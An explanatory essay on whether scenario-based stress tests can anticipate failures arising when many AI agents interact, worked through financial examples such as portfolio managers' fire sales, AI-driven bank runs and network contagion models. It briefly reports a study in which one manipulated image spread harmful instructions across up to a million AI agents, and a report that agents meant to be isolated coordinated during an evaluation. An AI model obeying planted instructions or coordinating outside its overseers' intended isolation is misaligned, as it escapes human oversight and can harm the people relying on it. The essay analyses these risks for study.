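# Whether scenario-based stress tests can anticipate failures that arise only when many AI systems interact

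## What a stress test contains and what an interaction failure is

In a stress test, people imagine a bad event and work out its effects on a firm, a sector or a whole system. Bank supervisors, for instance, use stress tests to judge whether a bank could absorb the losses of a deep recession. In a scenario-based stress test, the organisers fix the shock in advance, such as a given jump in interest rates or a large borrower's default on a certain day, and trace its consequences.

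A stress test of each participant on its own may miss failures that arise only because many participants react to one another. This matters for artificial intelligence because AI systems increasingly act alongside one another. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that groups of AI agents already trade million-dollar assets, while developers still build and test their systems in isolation. Most of the evidence on whether scenario tests can anticipate such failures comes from finance, where supervisors have the longest record of testing whole systems and of investigating failures involving algorithms.

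### The parts of a stress test

A scenario-based test has five parts, though organisers do not always spell out all of them. The *scenario* is the shock. The *starting positions* are what each participant owns, owes and has promised when the shock hits. The *response rules* are assumptions about what each participant does next, such as hold, sell, borrow or stop lending. A *model of how effects spread* calculates how those actions change conditions for everyone else. For example, a sale lowers a price, and a default causes a loss for the lender. The *outcome measure* is what the organisers measure at the end, such as a bank's remaining capital or whether a market still functions.

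The Bank of England's system-wide exploratory scenario (SWES; Bank of England, 2024) has all five. Its scenario was a sudden geopolitical crisis lasting ten business days, with daily paths for about 40 market variables and the default of a mid-sized hedge fund (an investment fund that often trades with borrowed money). The starting positions were the balance sheets of around 50 firms on 31 October 2023. For the response rules, the Bank asked the firms what they would do. Its staff then added up the answers, scaled them to the whole market and ran a second round with worse credit conditions, based on the firms' first-round answers. The outcome measure was the state of several British markets rather than the health of any one firm.

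A stress test's results depend on the positions firms hold at the start. On the chosen date, hedge funds were net lenders of cash in the market for short-term loans against British government bonds. During 2024 they became large net borrowers, so the same scenario run a year later would have started from different positions.

Response rules matter at least as much. *Foundations of system-wide financial stress testing with heterogeneous institutions* (Farmer, Kleinnijenhuis and colleagues, 2020) describes a financial system by its institutions, contracts, markets, constraints and behaviour, and uses this description to build a stress test of the European system. One of its main results is that the system's resilience depended heavily on whether banks were willing to use their capital buffers, the funds they hold to absorb losses.

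The scenario can also overlap with the model of spread. Historical price falls already include the effects of panic selling at the time. If an organiser copies such a fall into the scenario and then adds the effects of participants' selling, those effects are counted twice. Farmer, Kleinnijenhuis and colleagues, in *Handbook of Financial Stress Testing*, list this double-counting among the problems of scenario design that still need work.

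Organisers commonly aim for a shock that is "severe but plausible", as the Bank of England describes the shocks in the SWES. The shock should be bad enough to strain the participants, but a sensible person should be able to believe in it. The usual evidence of plausibility is that something similar has happened before. The Bank's scenario raised the yields on British government bonds by 115 basis points (hundredths of a percentage point), slightly less than the rise during the 2022 crisis in that market. It also raised the extra yield that investors demand on sterling corporate bonds by 130 basis points, about as much as in the "dash for cash" at the start of the Covid pandemic. Much of the severity came from both rises happening at once.

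Precedent can be a poor guide to severity, however. *Macro stress tests and crises*, a 2009 article in the quarterly review of the Bank for International Settlements, compared simple stress tests with a large sample of real banking crises. It found that the vast majority of scenarios drawn from historical data were too mild, unless the economy was already weak before the crisis. Also, "severe but plausible" describes only the scenario, so a test can still combine a carefully chosen shock with a careless assumption about how people or programs will respond.

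### Ten portfolio managers

A small example shows how much that assumption can matter. Ten AI portfolio managers, programs that invest money for clients, all hold the same asset, whose price starts at 100. Each manager's only rule is to sell everything as soon as the price has fallen by a set threshold from its starting value. Each sale lowers the price by another 2% of the starting value. Nobody buys, and each manager can sell only once.

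The tester applies a shock of 5%, checks which managers have reached their thresholds, lowers the price by 2 for each of them, and checks again, stopping when no further manager sells. Researchers use the same loop on banks. *The effect of heterogeneity on financial contagion due to overlapping portfolios*, a 2017 paper on banks that own the same assets, starts from an outside shock and passes on its impact round by round until no new bank defaults.

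The rule also fits in a formula. Write *s* for the shock and *F* for the final fall, both in per cent of the starting price, and let *N(F)* be the number of managers whose threshold is *F* or lower. Then

*F* = *s* + 2 × *N(F)*,

and the price comes to rest at the smallest *F*, no smaller than *s*, that satisfies the equation. With a shock of 5%:

| Managers in the test | Thresholds | Managers that sell | Final fall |
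|---|---|---|---|
| One, alone | 5% | 1 | 7% |
| Ten together | all 5% | 10 | 25% |
| Ten together | 5%, 8%, 11% and so on to 32% | 1 | 7% |

With identical thresholds, the shock causes all ten managers to sell at once, and their selling accounts for 20 points of the 25-point fall. With staggered thresholds, the first sale takes the price to 93, but the next manager would sell only at 92, so the selling stops. A shock of 4.9% would not cause any manager to sell in any of the three tests.

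Farmer and colleagues found the same pattern in their model of Europe. With the same results in the tests of individual banks, the whole system could be stable or unstable, depending on how strongly it amplified shocks. In the example, the test of a single manager gives 7%, as does one of the two groups, while the other group gives 25%.

The numbers are illustrative. Real markets have buyers, the effect of a sale varies with the state of the market, and managers change their rules. But *System-Wide Financial Stress Testing with Heterogeneous Institutions* (Kleinnijenhuis, Nahai-Williamson and colleagues, 2020) describes the same loop of falling prices and forced sales in the financial crisis that began with American mortgages. Falling prices of mortgage-backed securities led lenders to demand more collateral from hedge funds, which sold securities to raise it and pushed prices down further.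 The threshold in that case was a lender's demand. AI trading agents can face thresholds too. *Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Finance* (Aldridge, An and colleagues, 2026) describes learning agents whose orders pass through a portfolio-insurance rule. The rule protects a minimum level of wealth and lets the agent hold risky assets only in proportion to its wealth above that minimum, so losses shrink the permitted holding.

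### Tests of one firm, one sector and a whole system

A single-firm test follows one participant through the scenario. A sector test does the same for many participants of one type, such as all large banks. A system-wide test covers different types (banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds) and also tracks how each participant's actions affect the others. The Bank of England says that traditional tests of firms usually stay within one sector and leave out its interactions with the rest of the system. Banque de France and Bank of England's *System-wide stress testing* (2026), a report to the G7 governments, likewise says that sector tests show the weak points within each category of firm but often miss the dynamics between categories that amplify stress.

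A test can include every participant without being system-wide. If an organiser carefully tested all ten managers with identical thresholds one at a time, each test would give a result of 7%, and neither averaging nor adding those results would give 25%. To produce the 25%, each manager's sale has to affect the price to which the other nine respond.

Organisers can include such feedback in a test by modelling everything, for instance with an agent-based model, which simulates many separate decision-makers, or by involving real firms. According to the Bank of England, models suit the study of system-wide dynamics but struggle to capture complicated behaviour under stress, which firms can describe themselves.

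Most AI safety testing resembles the single-firm test. Hammond and colleagues wrote in early 2025 that, as far as they knew, developers of the most advanced models ran security tests only on individual systems.

### What counts as an interaction failure

An interaction failure is a failure of a group of systems, each of which meets its own specification and passes its own test. Suppose a portfolio manager passes if the price falls by no more than 10% when it is tested alone. Ten managers with identical selling thresholds each pass, with a fall of 7%. When they operate together, each sells exactly when its rule requires, and their combined sales bring the price down by 25%.

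Whether it is safe for a manager to sell everything after a 5% fall depends on the thresholds of the other nine managers, which neither the specification nor the single test covers. One manager in the staggered group follows this rule and does little harm, so it is not simply a bad rule that a competent specification would have forbidden.

Hammond and colleagues built an example outside finance. They trained one language model on the American convention of pulling over to the right for an emergency vehicle and another on the Indian convention of pulling over to the left. The specialised models failed to clear a path in 31 of 40 simulated scenes, compared with 2 of 40 for base models without this training. The experiment is small, and the researchers chose conventions that clash, so the failure rate is not an estimate of how often such clashes would happen on real roads. It does show that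 models can fail together even when each follows a rule that works in its own country.

Other widespread failures look much like interaction failures from the outside. In a shared outage, all ten managers rent computing power from one company and stop at the same moment when its data centre fails. With a copied fault, all ten run on the same model, which misreads a minus sign in the price data. One can distinguish these cases from an interaction failure by imagining the same event with the links between the systems cut. If sales had no effect on the price, the 25% fall in the example would shrink to the original 5%. The outage and the misreading would still happen, since each manager would have failed alone. A test of a single manager could therefore have caught the misreading, provided that the test included negative numbers.

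*Mathematical Modeling of Systemic Risk in Financial Networks* (2019) similarly separates the event that triggers a banking crisis from the spread of distress afterwards. Similar portfolios weaken the system by exposing banks to the same initial shock, but this is not contagion in the narrow sense because distress has not yet passed from one bank to another.

Similarity between systems can still contribute to an interaction failure, as the ten identical thresholds do. Hammond and colleagues note that a market can become unstable when agents with similar strategies react to the same signal and all sell together. They expect the problem to grow if a few AI models make the decisions for a very large number of seemingly different agents. A shared model can therefore lead to either a copied fault or an interaction failure, depending on whether the harm spreads through the systems' reactions to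 one another.

Deliberate attacks are harder to classify. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Gu and colleagues in which a single manipulated image spread harmful instructions through a network of up to one million AI agents during their routine exchanges. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the network's size, so each tenfold increase in agents added about the same number of steps. The instructions spread through interaction, but only after someone had searched for an image that would work. A tester who wants to cover attacks must also search for the worst input, whereas the ten managers can fail on an ordinary bad day. That is a good reason to treat attacks separately from interaction failures, even though the two can share a mechanism.

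Hammond and colleagues cast their net wider. They leave out risks that could arise in essentially the same way with a single AI system, but include both attacks and the correlated failures of agents that share a model. They sort failures by what the agents want and by whether people want them to cooperate:

- *Miscoordination* is a failure to cooperate among agents with the same goal, as with the two drivers.
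- *Conflict* is a failure to cooperate among agents with different goals.
- *Collusion* is cooperation where people want competition, for instance between sellers in a market.

They also list seven risk factors that can cause such failures: information asymmetries, network effects, selection pressures, destabilising dynamics, problems of commitment and trust, emergent agency, and multi-agent security.

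The example of the ten managers counts as conflict under Hammond and colleagues' definition, which covers any outcome among agents with partly different goals that could be better for some of them without being worse for the others. If nobody had sold, the price would have stayed at 95, leaving nearly all the managers better off and none worse off. The example combines two of the risk factors, a network effect (all the agents are alike) and a destabilising dynamic (a feedback loop in which a falling price causes sales, which lower the price further).

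Writers often call such failures "emergent". Hammond and colleagues define emergent behaviour as behaviour that a whole with interacting parts shows but none of the parts shows when viewed individually, and the 25% fall fits that definition. Anybody with the ten thresholds and the 2% price effect can calculate the fall in one line, so "emergent" here does not mean mysterious or unpredictable in principle. Hammond and colleagues separately discuss the possibility that a group of agents acquires goals or capabilities that no member has, and they call discussions of this among advanced AI agents necessarily quite speculative. An interaction failure does not require the group to acquire such goals or capabilities.

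### Three meanings of "anticipate"

Whether a stress test can anticipate a failure depends on what "anticipate" means. It can mean *forecasting an event*, such as saying that a crash will happen or how likely one is within a given period. The Bank of England says the SWES is hypothetical and not a forecast. The ten-manager example is not a forecast either, because it contains no information on whether a 5% shock is coming.

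It can also mean *revealing a mechanism*, which means showing that participants' reactions to a certain kind of shock will amplify it by a certain route. The second row of the table does this for identical thresholds. The Bank of England considers this kind of insight into behaviour and interactions to be the main value of its exercise. However, Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis (2012), in *Stress-testing macro stress testing*, judged that the tests of their day, which applied economy-wide shocks, were poor early-warning devices but could be quite effective for managing a crisis under way. By early warning they meant identifying vulnerabilities in seemingly calm times and prompting a remedy. Their criticism therefore applies to revealing mechanisms as well as to forecasting, because a test that leaves a vulnerability hidden until the crisis has not revealed the mechanism either.

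Finally, it can mean *showing that the system would survive losses of a given size, whatever their cause*. For example, in 2022 funds that use borrowing and derivatives to help British pension schemes match their future payments nearly collapsed when bond yields soared. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee afterwards recommended that these funds hold enough collateral to withstand a rise in yields of around 250 basis points. The collateral works the same way whether the rise comes from a government budget, a war or other funds' selling.

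This kind of survival does not require knowing the ten managers' thresholds. Each manager can sell only once, so their selling can never add more than 20 points, and a 5% shock can never end in a fall of more than 25%. A client who can bear a 25% loss will therefore survive that shock whatever the thresholds are. The client still has to know how many managers there are and how far each sale moves the price. Farmer and colleagues warn that real banks' capital buffers may turn out far too small if supervisors set them without looking at the whole system. In the example, a supervisor who looks only at the test of a single manager would ask for a 7% buffer, and one who has overlooked an eleventh manager would ask for 25% when the worst case is 27%.

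## The case that predefined scenarios miss failures that start inside the system

A test can miss a failure because its shock was too small or its model was careless, and a better test would put that right. The broader objection to predefined scenarios is that even well-made ones will miss failures that start among the participants. It rests on four premises:

1. Organisers draw their scenarios from past shocks, and the next failure may have no precedent.
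2. A scenario puts the shock outside the system, whereas an interaction failure comes from inside.
3. A scenario test fixes the participants' responses, whereas real participants choose their own.
4. Participants can interact in more ways than anyone can list.

If all four hold, a system could pass every scenario on a list and still fail.

Danielsson and Uthemann (2023) accept a version of each premise in *On the use of artificial intelligence in financial regulations*. They argue that every financial crisis is unique in its details, that past prices are little help in predicting how participants will affect one another in a crisis, that participants change their decision rules when regulations change, and that supervisors can monitor only a small part of an almost infinitely complex system. They criticize regulation that relies on past data, especially with the help of AI, so applying their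 argument to scenario tests stretches it a little.

The premises about responses and about listing interactions depend on how modellers build a test and how many tests they can run, while those about past shocks and outside shocks concern the scenario itself.

### Scenarios drawn from past shocks

Before the financial crisis of 2007–08, central banks and the International Monetary Fund regularly ran macro stress tests, which apply an economy-wide shock such as a recession to a country's banks. Borio, Drehmann and Tsatsaronis knew of none that had detected the weaknesses behind the crisis, and this period is a large part of why they consider the tests poor early warnings. The tests had generally found that the banks could cope. Those results were arguably worse than none, because a supervisor without them might have kept looking for weaknesses.

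In *Macro stress tests and crises*, Alfaro and Drehmann took real banking crises and built the kind of scenario a tester could have drawn beforehand from each country's own record of economic growth. Most of these scenarios were too mild compared with what growth then did, except in economies that were already weak. Most macro tests are designed for that situation, in which a recession makes borrowers default and their defaults hurt the banks. When a crisis starts among the banks while the economy looks healthy, the deep recession comes afterwards, and the earlier growth figures give little hint of it.

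Making the shocks bigger may not solve the problem, because the result can jump when participants act on thresholds. With the ten identical portfolio managers, a test with a 4.9% shock shows nothing wrong, while one with a 5% shock shows a 25% fall. An organiser who sets the shock slightly too low therefore gets no sign that a slightly larger one would reveal a failure.

Test organisers also have few past crises to copy. Danielsson and Uthemann cite a database in which a typical member of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, has a systemic crisis one year in 43. At that rate, sixty years of one country's records would contain one or two crisis years. An organiser can borrow crises from other countries, but then has to decide which are similar enough to apply at home.

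The details of a new crisis may not resemble any predefined scenario. The 2008 crisis spread mainly through American mortgages to risky borrowers, which banks had packaged into securities. Banks kept the safest and the riskiest slices, which their risk models handled poorly. Danielsson and Uthemann say that this was obvious afterwards but practically impossible to discover before, since an analyst faces a huge number of signals, most of them false alarms. They call it almost axiomatic that crises surprise the authorities, who would otherwise have taken precautions.

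That remark both explains the historical evidence and weakens it. If a test finds a weakness and supervisors correct it, no crisis follows and nobody counts the test as a success. A record made up only of crises leaves those cases out, so it can show that tests missed the failures that happened, but not what share of all potential failures they missed. Still, the pre-2008 tests passed banking systems that soon needed rescue, and those results were wrong however many crises were prevented elsewhere.

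The same two economists also give a reason to expect more from history than their account of 2008 suggests. In their view, three weaknesses lie behind every crisis: heavy borrowing, a rush into the safest assets under stress, and a system too opaque for participants to trust one another. A stress-test organiser can therefore look for firms that borrow heavily against assets that few people could value in a panic, without guessing which asset will cause the trouble. The scenario would then test the right kind of weakness even if it got the events wrong.

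A scenario-based stress test needs information on who holds what, and in 2008 nobody had an overview of the whole market for packaged mortgage loans. Even a test that assumed the right fall in mortgage prices would have lacked data on who held those loans. Part of the failure before 2008 therefore came from missing data rather than from basing scenarios on the past. According to Danielsson and Uthemann, compulsory reporting of trades has since improved the data, though authorities still keep much of it from one another.

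So organisers base scenarios on past shocks more from habit than necessity. They can invent a shock without precedent or combine familiar shocks in a new way, as the Bank of England did when its scenario raised government and corporate borrowing costs together. But scenarios also have to be plausible, and the easiest way to persuade a bank's board that a shock could happen is to point to a time when it did.

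### Risk from outside and risk from inside

The objection about where shocks start goes back to a distinction Jon Danielsson and Hyun Song Shin drew in 2002. Analysts treat *exogenous risk* as coming from outside the system, like the weather, and measure it by applying statistics to past outcomes, usually prices. *Endogenous risk* arises from strategic interaction among the people and firms in the system. It appears mainly under extreme stress, when participants try to save themselves and stop trusting one another.

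The ten managers with identical thresholds show why past prices can hide this kind of failure. Suppose that for twenty years no piece of bad news has lowered the price by more than 4.9%. No manager has sold, and every fall has exactly matched the news behind it. A statistician who studied this record would find no sign that the managers amplify anything, because the 20 points of extra selling exist only in their rules.

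A sell-off can also start without any bad news about the asset. Suppose three of the ten clients close their accounts on the same day, for unrelated reasons, and their managers sell. The price falls by 6%, which is past the other seven managers' 5% thresholds, so they sell too and the price ends 20% down.

Yet a scenario could have covered this event. An organiser who applied a 6% fall to the remaining seven managers, and included each sale's effect on the price, would also have arrived at 20%. The cause of the fall makes no difference here, because the seven react to the price, not to why it fell. Whether a shock counts as internal or external depends partly on where the organiser draws the boundary of the system. A test goes wrong when it leaves out the managers' reactions, or when no organiser thinks a 6% fall on a quiet day is worth testing.

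Some failures are hard to capture in predefined scenarios because a gradual change in the participants themselves triggers them. Danielsson and Uthemann model how this could happen as AI agents replace human traders.

### A model of runs with AI traders

Danielsson and Uthemann (2025), in *Artificial intelligence and financial crises*, ask when traders will rush for the exit together. Each trader chooses to *run*, by selling assets or withdrawing money, or to *stay*. The model has these quantities:

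- θ (theta) is the resilience of the system, measured as the share of traders whose exit it can withstand. A crisis happens when the share that gets out reaches θ.
- *c* is the cost of staying, such as the cost of financing a position.
- *b* is what a trader who stays receives if there is no crisis. It is larger than *c*.
- μ (mu) is the share of traders that are AI agents. The rest are human.
- *p* is the probability that a human who tries to run gets out in time. AI agents always do.

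A trader who stays gets *b* − *c* if there is no crisis and loses *c* if there is one. A trader who runs gets zero. A human trader who tries to run and fails gets the same payoff as one who stayed.

Each trader has an imprecise private estimate of θ and runs if it is low enough. The first case is a market in which every attempt to run succeeds. A trader whose estimate is on the borderline cannot tell whether the others are more or less worried, and in this type of model treats every share of runners, from none to all, as equally likely. The chance that the share stays below θ is then θ, so staying is worth θ*b* − *c* on average. That equals zero when θ = *c*/*b*, and below this level everybody prefers to run.

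Now let some humans be too slow. If all the traders tried to run, the share that got out would be (1 − μ)*p* + μ, which is the successful humans plus all the AI agents. Every smaller rush shrinks in the same proportion, and so does the level of resilience at which a run begins:

θ* = (*c*/*b*)[(1 − μ)*p* + μ].

A run happens when θ is below θ*. Suppose that *c*/*b* is 0.4 and that humans succeed half the time, so *p* is 0.5:

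| Share of AI agents (μ) | Share that gets out if all try | Crisis threshold (θ*) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.30 |
| 1 | 1.00 | 0.40 |

The threshold doubles even though the traders' payoffs and the quality of their information are the same in every row. Slow humans had been protecting the system, because many who wanted to leave could not leave fast enough to do harm. As faster traders replace them, staying becomes riskier for everyone, including the humans who remain.

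Suppose a system has a resilience of 0.35 and a scenario lowers it to 0.25. If AI agents make up less than a quarter of the traders, the system survives the shock. Between a quarter and three quarters, the same shock sets off a run. Above three quarters, the resilience needed to prevent a run exceeds 0.35, so a run starts without any shock. A test that the system passed when few traders were AI agents would not reveal these failures. To detect them, an organiser would have to vary the AI share, not just make the recession more severe.

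This is good but limited support for the premise that some failures start inside the system. In this version of the model, the system's weakness still decides the outcome, and a sufficiently resilient system never suffers a run. The mix of traders changes how much weakness the system can bear. The size of that effect depends on how slow the human traders are. If they got out nine times in ten, the threshold would rise only from 0.36 to 0.40 as the AI share went from zero to 100%. The figures are illustrations, not estimates of *b*, *c* or *p* for any real market. The model's traders also reason perfectly about one another, which real programs may not do.

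In the model, better information leaves the threshold where it is but makes the change there more abrupt. When traders have precise private estimates, almost all of them run below θ* and almost none run above it. If they instead rely heavily on the same public signal, as AI systems trained on similar data may do, the model can have more than one stable outcome for the same resilience. Each trader stays if it expects the others to stay and runs if it expects them to run, so even a scenario that specified the state of the economy exactly would not determine which outcome follows. Danielsson and Uthemann conclude that even a small, coordinated dose of false information could start a self-fulfilling run.

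They also expect AI to make markets calmer from day to day but extreme events more likely. If they are right, an organiser who sets the size of a shock from recent price movements will choose milder scenarios just as the danger grows.

### Deposits that move in minutes

Michael Barr, a governor of the US Federal Reserve, raised a similar concern about ordinary bank accounts in Milan on 16 November 2026, in *Speech by Governor Barr on some potential financial stability implications* (2026). According to Infobae's *Grandes bancos detectaron asistentes de IA que intentan operar en cuentas* (2026), Barr argued that customers have until now had to order each transfer, whereas an AI agent could notice a better return at another bank, or a sign of instability, and move the money at once. If many customers used similar agents, a bank run could unfold within minutes, faster than banks manage their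 cash and faster than regulators can step in.

CNA's *Fed's Barr warns on AI risks to financial system* reported that Barr saw a danger even when legitimate agents act for their customers. Each agent does what its owner wants, and the harm comes from the agents doing it together, as in an interaction failure. The possible trigger, a small gap in interest rates between two banks, is an everyday event that a test organiser looking for a severe shock would be unlikely to choose.

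He also said that traders who rely on a few AI models trained on overlapping data could respond to new information in similar ways, according to EconoTimes' *Fed Warns AI Agents Could Speed Bank Runs* (2026). These similar responses correspond to the shared signal in the economic model, and the speed of the transfers corresponds to the gap between human and AI success in getting out.

None of this describes a run that has happened. Barr was speaking for himself, and he said he was optimistic about AI in the long term, provided that people manage the risks. The Federal Reserve's latest survey gives limited support. In it, 87% of the contacts surveyed named AI as a risk to the financial system, but the worries that CNA lists from the survey are cyberattacks, complicated financing and a slowdown in AI earnings that sets off a broad fall in share prices.

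Deposit runs by AI agents may also be some way off. Crosman (2026), in *AI agent bank runs possible but unlikely, experts say*, points to technical hurdles and to the many depositors who leave their money where it is. In the model's terms, μ is still small for household deposits. This argument would weaken if banks and technology companies made it easy for customers to hand their accounts to an agent.

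### What a buffer can do without knowing the cause

Defenders of stress tests have a good answer to much of this. A buffer absorbs losses whatever their cause, so a scenario can be wrong in every detail and still serve its purpose if it leads a bank to hold enough cash. Barr himself relies on this reasoning. In remarks published by the Federal Reserve (2026) in June, he feared that weaker requirements for banks to hold cash and easily sold assets would make runs more likely or more severe.

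In the model of runs, the threshold θ* can never exceed *c*/*b*, because the share of traders that can get out is never more than 1. A supervisor who knew only that *c*/*b* was 0.4 could require a resilience above 0.40 without knowing how many traders were AI agents or how slow the humans were. This bound works like the 20-point limit on the ten managers' selling.

This holds only while traders act on private estimates. If they all see the same signal and know that the others see it too, expecting a run can be enough to cause one, provided the run would be large enough to break the system. With the figures in the table, ruling that out would take a resilience above 0.50 with no AI agents, 0.75 when half the traders are AI agents, and 1.00 when all of them are. In the last case, a bank would have to be able to repay everybody at once, which would leave little room for lending.

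The cost of staying may also rise during a panic, which would raise *c*/*b* and make yesterday's buffer too small. Cash that takes a day to arrive is little use in a run that lasts minutes. Partly for this reason, Danielsson and Uthemann propose central bank lending that starts without a human decision. If AI traders knew in advance that the central bank would step in at a certain price, they would have no reason to coordinate on a strategy that pays only if the price falls further. Like a buffer, this remedy works without anyone predicting the trigger, but someone still has to choose the price and the amount of money.

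### Finding a mechanism without its trigger

A scenario can also be useful when its shock is wrong, because the same reactions may follow from many causes. An organiser can test what would happen if a tenth of a bank's deposits left within an hour without knowing whether AI agents, a rumour or a payment fault would cause it. The test could reveal that the bank cannot turn its bonds into cash that quickly, or that it would have to sell assets that other banks also hold, and both findings would matter in any fast run.

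The defence works best where different triggers lead to the same chain of reactions, as with the 6% fall in the price of the managers' asset, and less well where the trigger changes the reaction. Agents that move money for a better interest rate might stop once the rates were equal, while agents that had detected signs of failure would keep withdrawing until the account was empty. A single scenario with a fixed outflow treats the two alike, and organisers can run a separate scenario for each only if they have thought of both.

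Danielsson and Uthemann still see a use for such exercises. They suggest that an authority's AI system could ask firms' AI systems how they would respond to an intervention, add up the answers and ask again. The Bank of England did something similar with people, but the AI version would be faster and run for more than two rounds. The test would still start from a hypothetical event, but the participants would supply the responses.

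### How much the argument proves

If the four premises are true, any list of scenarios could miss an interaction failure, but the right scenario could still expose a particular failure. For example, a scenario with a 5% shock and a rule that passes sales on to the price exposes the failure of the ten managers, and one that varies the AI share exposes the rising threshold in the model of runs.

Organisers can write unprecedented shocks into a test, and they can include a fall in price whether its cause lies inside or outside the system. So the argument depends mostly on how well a test represents reactions and how many interactions it leaves out. An organiser may omit an interaction because the system's designers believed they had prevented it. METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reported in August 2026 that AI agents meant to be isolated from one another had coordinated during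 an evaluation in July.

If a system fails a scenario, and the assumptions about its participants are reasonable, the organiser has found something to repair. A pass is evidence only about the shock, positions and responses in that scenario. Before 2007, supervisors could take a pass as evidence that the banks were sound, but that inference held only if every premise of the critics' argument was false.

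## Network contagion models and the behaviour they leave out

Economists use network contagion models to study how one bank's losses spread to other firms through the debts and shared holdings that link them. In the simplest models, a bank pays what it can and does nothing else. Later versions add reactions, especially forced sales of assets, and produce much larger losses.

### Three banks settle their debts

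Eisenberg and Noe's *Systemic Risk in Financial Systems* (2001) models how much each firm in a network can pay when that depends on what the others pay it. Suppose bank A owes bank B 10, and B owes bank C 10. A had 12 in cash but lost 8 on a bad investment, leaving it with 4. B has 3 in cash, and C owes nothing.

The model has three rules, which *Network models of financial systemic risk* (2017) sets out in detail. A bank never pays more than it has. It pays its creditors as much as it can before its owners keep anything. If it cannot pay in full, it divides the money among its creditors in proportion to what it owes each of them. Write *p*ᵢ for what bank *i* pays in total, *L*ᵢ for what it owes, *e*ᵢ for its own cash and *s*ⱼᵢ for the share of bank *j*'s debts that *j* owes to *i*. Then

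*p*ᵢ = min(*L*ᵢ, *e*ᵢ + the sum over all *j* of *s*ⱼᵢ*p*ⱼ).

A set of payments that satisfies this equation for every bank at once is a *clearing vector*. Eisenberg and Noe find it with a procedure they call the fictitious default algorithm:

1. Assume that every bank pays in full. B would then have 13 and could pay its 10, but A has only 4.
2. Set A's payment to 4. B now has 7, so it fails too.
3. Set B's payment to 7. C receives 7 and owes nothing, so no further bank fails and the procedure stops.

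C loses 3, so the investment loss of 8 has fallen on A's owners (2), B's owners (3) and C (3). As Upper (2011) points out in *Simulation methods to assess the danger of contagion in interbank markets*, the rounds are only a way of computing the answer. In the model itself, all the failures happen at once.

Eisenberg and Noe proved that a clearing vector always exists and that, under mild conditions, there is only one. Without those conditions there can be several. For example, if two banks have no cash and owe each other 10, the rules allow both to pay 10 or both to pay nothing. In such cases, modellers take the vector with the largest payments. *A Dynamic Default Contagion Model* (2019) justifies this choice on the ground that it leaves every institution best off. The choice is sensible for an orderly settlement, but it excludes the worse outcome, which could occur in a panic.

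### A run on a sound bank

Now suppose A never made the bad investment and still holds 12. In the clearing model, A pays 10, B pays 10 and nobody loses anything. But suppose A's debt is due on Friday, while C can demand its money at any time. On Monday C hears a rumour about B and demands its 10. B has 3 in hand and fails, although it owes only 10 and owns 13, including the 10 that A would have paid on Friday.

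The clearing model cannot show this failure, however large a shock the tester applies, because it settles all debts at the same moment. It also leaves out C's decision. B might save itself by selling its claim on A, which is worth 10, for at least 7, so B's survival depends on what C decides and what a buyer would pay that Monday.

This example is closer to an interaction failure than the first, because every bank is solvent and C does only what its contract allows. In the first example, A would have failed even if tested alone.

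Upper describes a simulation by Müller of the Swiss banking system in which all the banks start solvent and then recall their loans to one another. About 20% of the banks, with just over half of the system's assets, could not repay at once. Their defaults spread until banks with almost 90% of the assets had run out of cash, though only banks with just under 5% of the assets were insolvent. Müller imposed the recall rather than deriving it from the banks' decisions, so the simulation does not show how a recall might start.

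### Why simulated defaults rarely spread

Most researchers who apply network models to real banking systems study defaults, not loan recalls. They typically take the debts between banks, assume that one bank fails, and count how many others the losses bring down. Upper reviewed more than 15 such studies and concluded that such contagion is unlikely, but could destroy a substantial part of a banking system if it happened.

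The estimates vary widely. In a German study, banks with about three quarters of the system's assets failed in the worst case, but this fell to 15% once the researchers included guarantees from the state and other banks. Studies of Belgium, Italy and Britain put the worst case at 16–20%, while those of Sweden, Hungary and Switzerland found little danger. Some of the differences come from the data, because researchers who did not know which banks had lent to which often assumed that each bank spread its lending as evenly as possible. Upper expects this assumption to make contagion look less likely but more severe than it is.

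Contagion is rare partly because the model's clearing rules pass losses on without adding to them. In the three-bank example, the owners and C together lost the same 8 that A lost. Among the ten portfolio managers, by contrast, selling creates most of the loss.

Each bank's capital also absorbs part of the loss before it reaches the next bank. For A to bring down B, A must lose more than 5, which is its own capital of 2 plus B's capital of 3. A direct loss of just over 3 would bring down B. In *How likely is contagion in financial networks?*, Glasserman and Young (2015) use this kind of reasoning to derive limits on how much a network can add to losses, based on each firm's size, its borrowing and the share of its debts that other financial firms hold. An earlier version of their work concludes that the expected addition is small unless banks differ greatly in size and depend heavily on one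 another for funding. Glasserman and Young also stress the mechanisms that add losses, such as bankruptcy costs and falls in the value of a bank's debt when people lose confidence in it.

The historical evidence is inconclusive on whether such contagion matters. Upper knew of no bank that had failed because of losses on loans to other banks, though the 1974 collapse of the German bank Herstatt arguably came close to causing such a failure. But governments rescue many banks before their creditors lose money. In one sample of 104 failures, mostly of large banks, almost three quarters involved a bailout of some kind.

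Upper's main criticism is that banks in these simulations "sit tight" while other banks get into trouble. Trouble usually shows well before a bank fails, and its lenders may then refuse to renew loans or cut its credit lines, which can cause the failure they fear. For months before the American investment bank Lehman Brothers collapsed in September 2008, the cost of insuring its debt rose and it found it harder to borrow. No major institution then failed because of its direct exposure to Lehman. The damage came from uncertainty about who would lose money, and from a run on money market funds, which none of the simulations included. Upper judged the models unready for stress testing because stress tests concern periods when banks react quickly.

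### Banks that sell

In the next generation of models, banks can sell assets after a loss, so losses spread through falling prices, as they do among the ten portfolio managers. This can happen even if no bank fails or owes another bank anything.

How much a bank sells depends on the model's rule for how banks respond to losses. In *Vulnerable banks* (Greenwood, Landier and Thesmar, 2015), a bank that has lost money sells assets to return to its target leverage, the ratio of its assets to its capital. *Fire sales, indirect contagion and systemic stress testing* (Cont and Schaanning, 2017) instead assumes that a bank sells only when losses push its leverage above a regulatory limit.

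Consider a bank with assets of 100 and capital of 5, which gives a leverage of 20. Under the first rule it always returns to 20. Under the second, it sells just enough to get back to a limit of 33. Leaving aside the effect of its own sales on the price, it sells the following amounts:

| Fall in the value of its assets | Capital left | Sales to return to a leverage of 20 | Sales to return to the limit of 33 |
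|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4 | 19 | 0 |
| 2% | 3 | 38 | 0 |
| 3% | 2 | 57 | 31 |

With a target, the bank's sales grow steadily with the shock, whereas with a limit it sells nothing until the shock slightly exceeds 2%, and then sales grow quickly. A tester who applied a 2% shock would conclude that the bank sells more than a third of its assets under the target and nothing under the limit.

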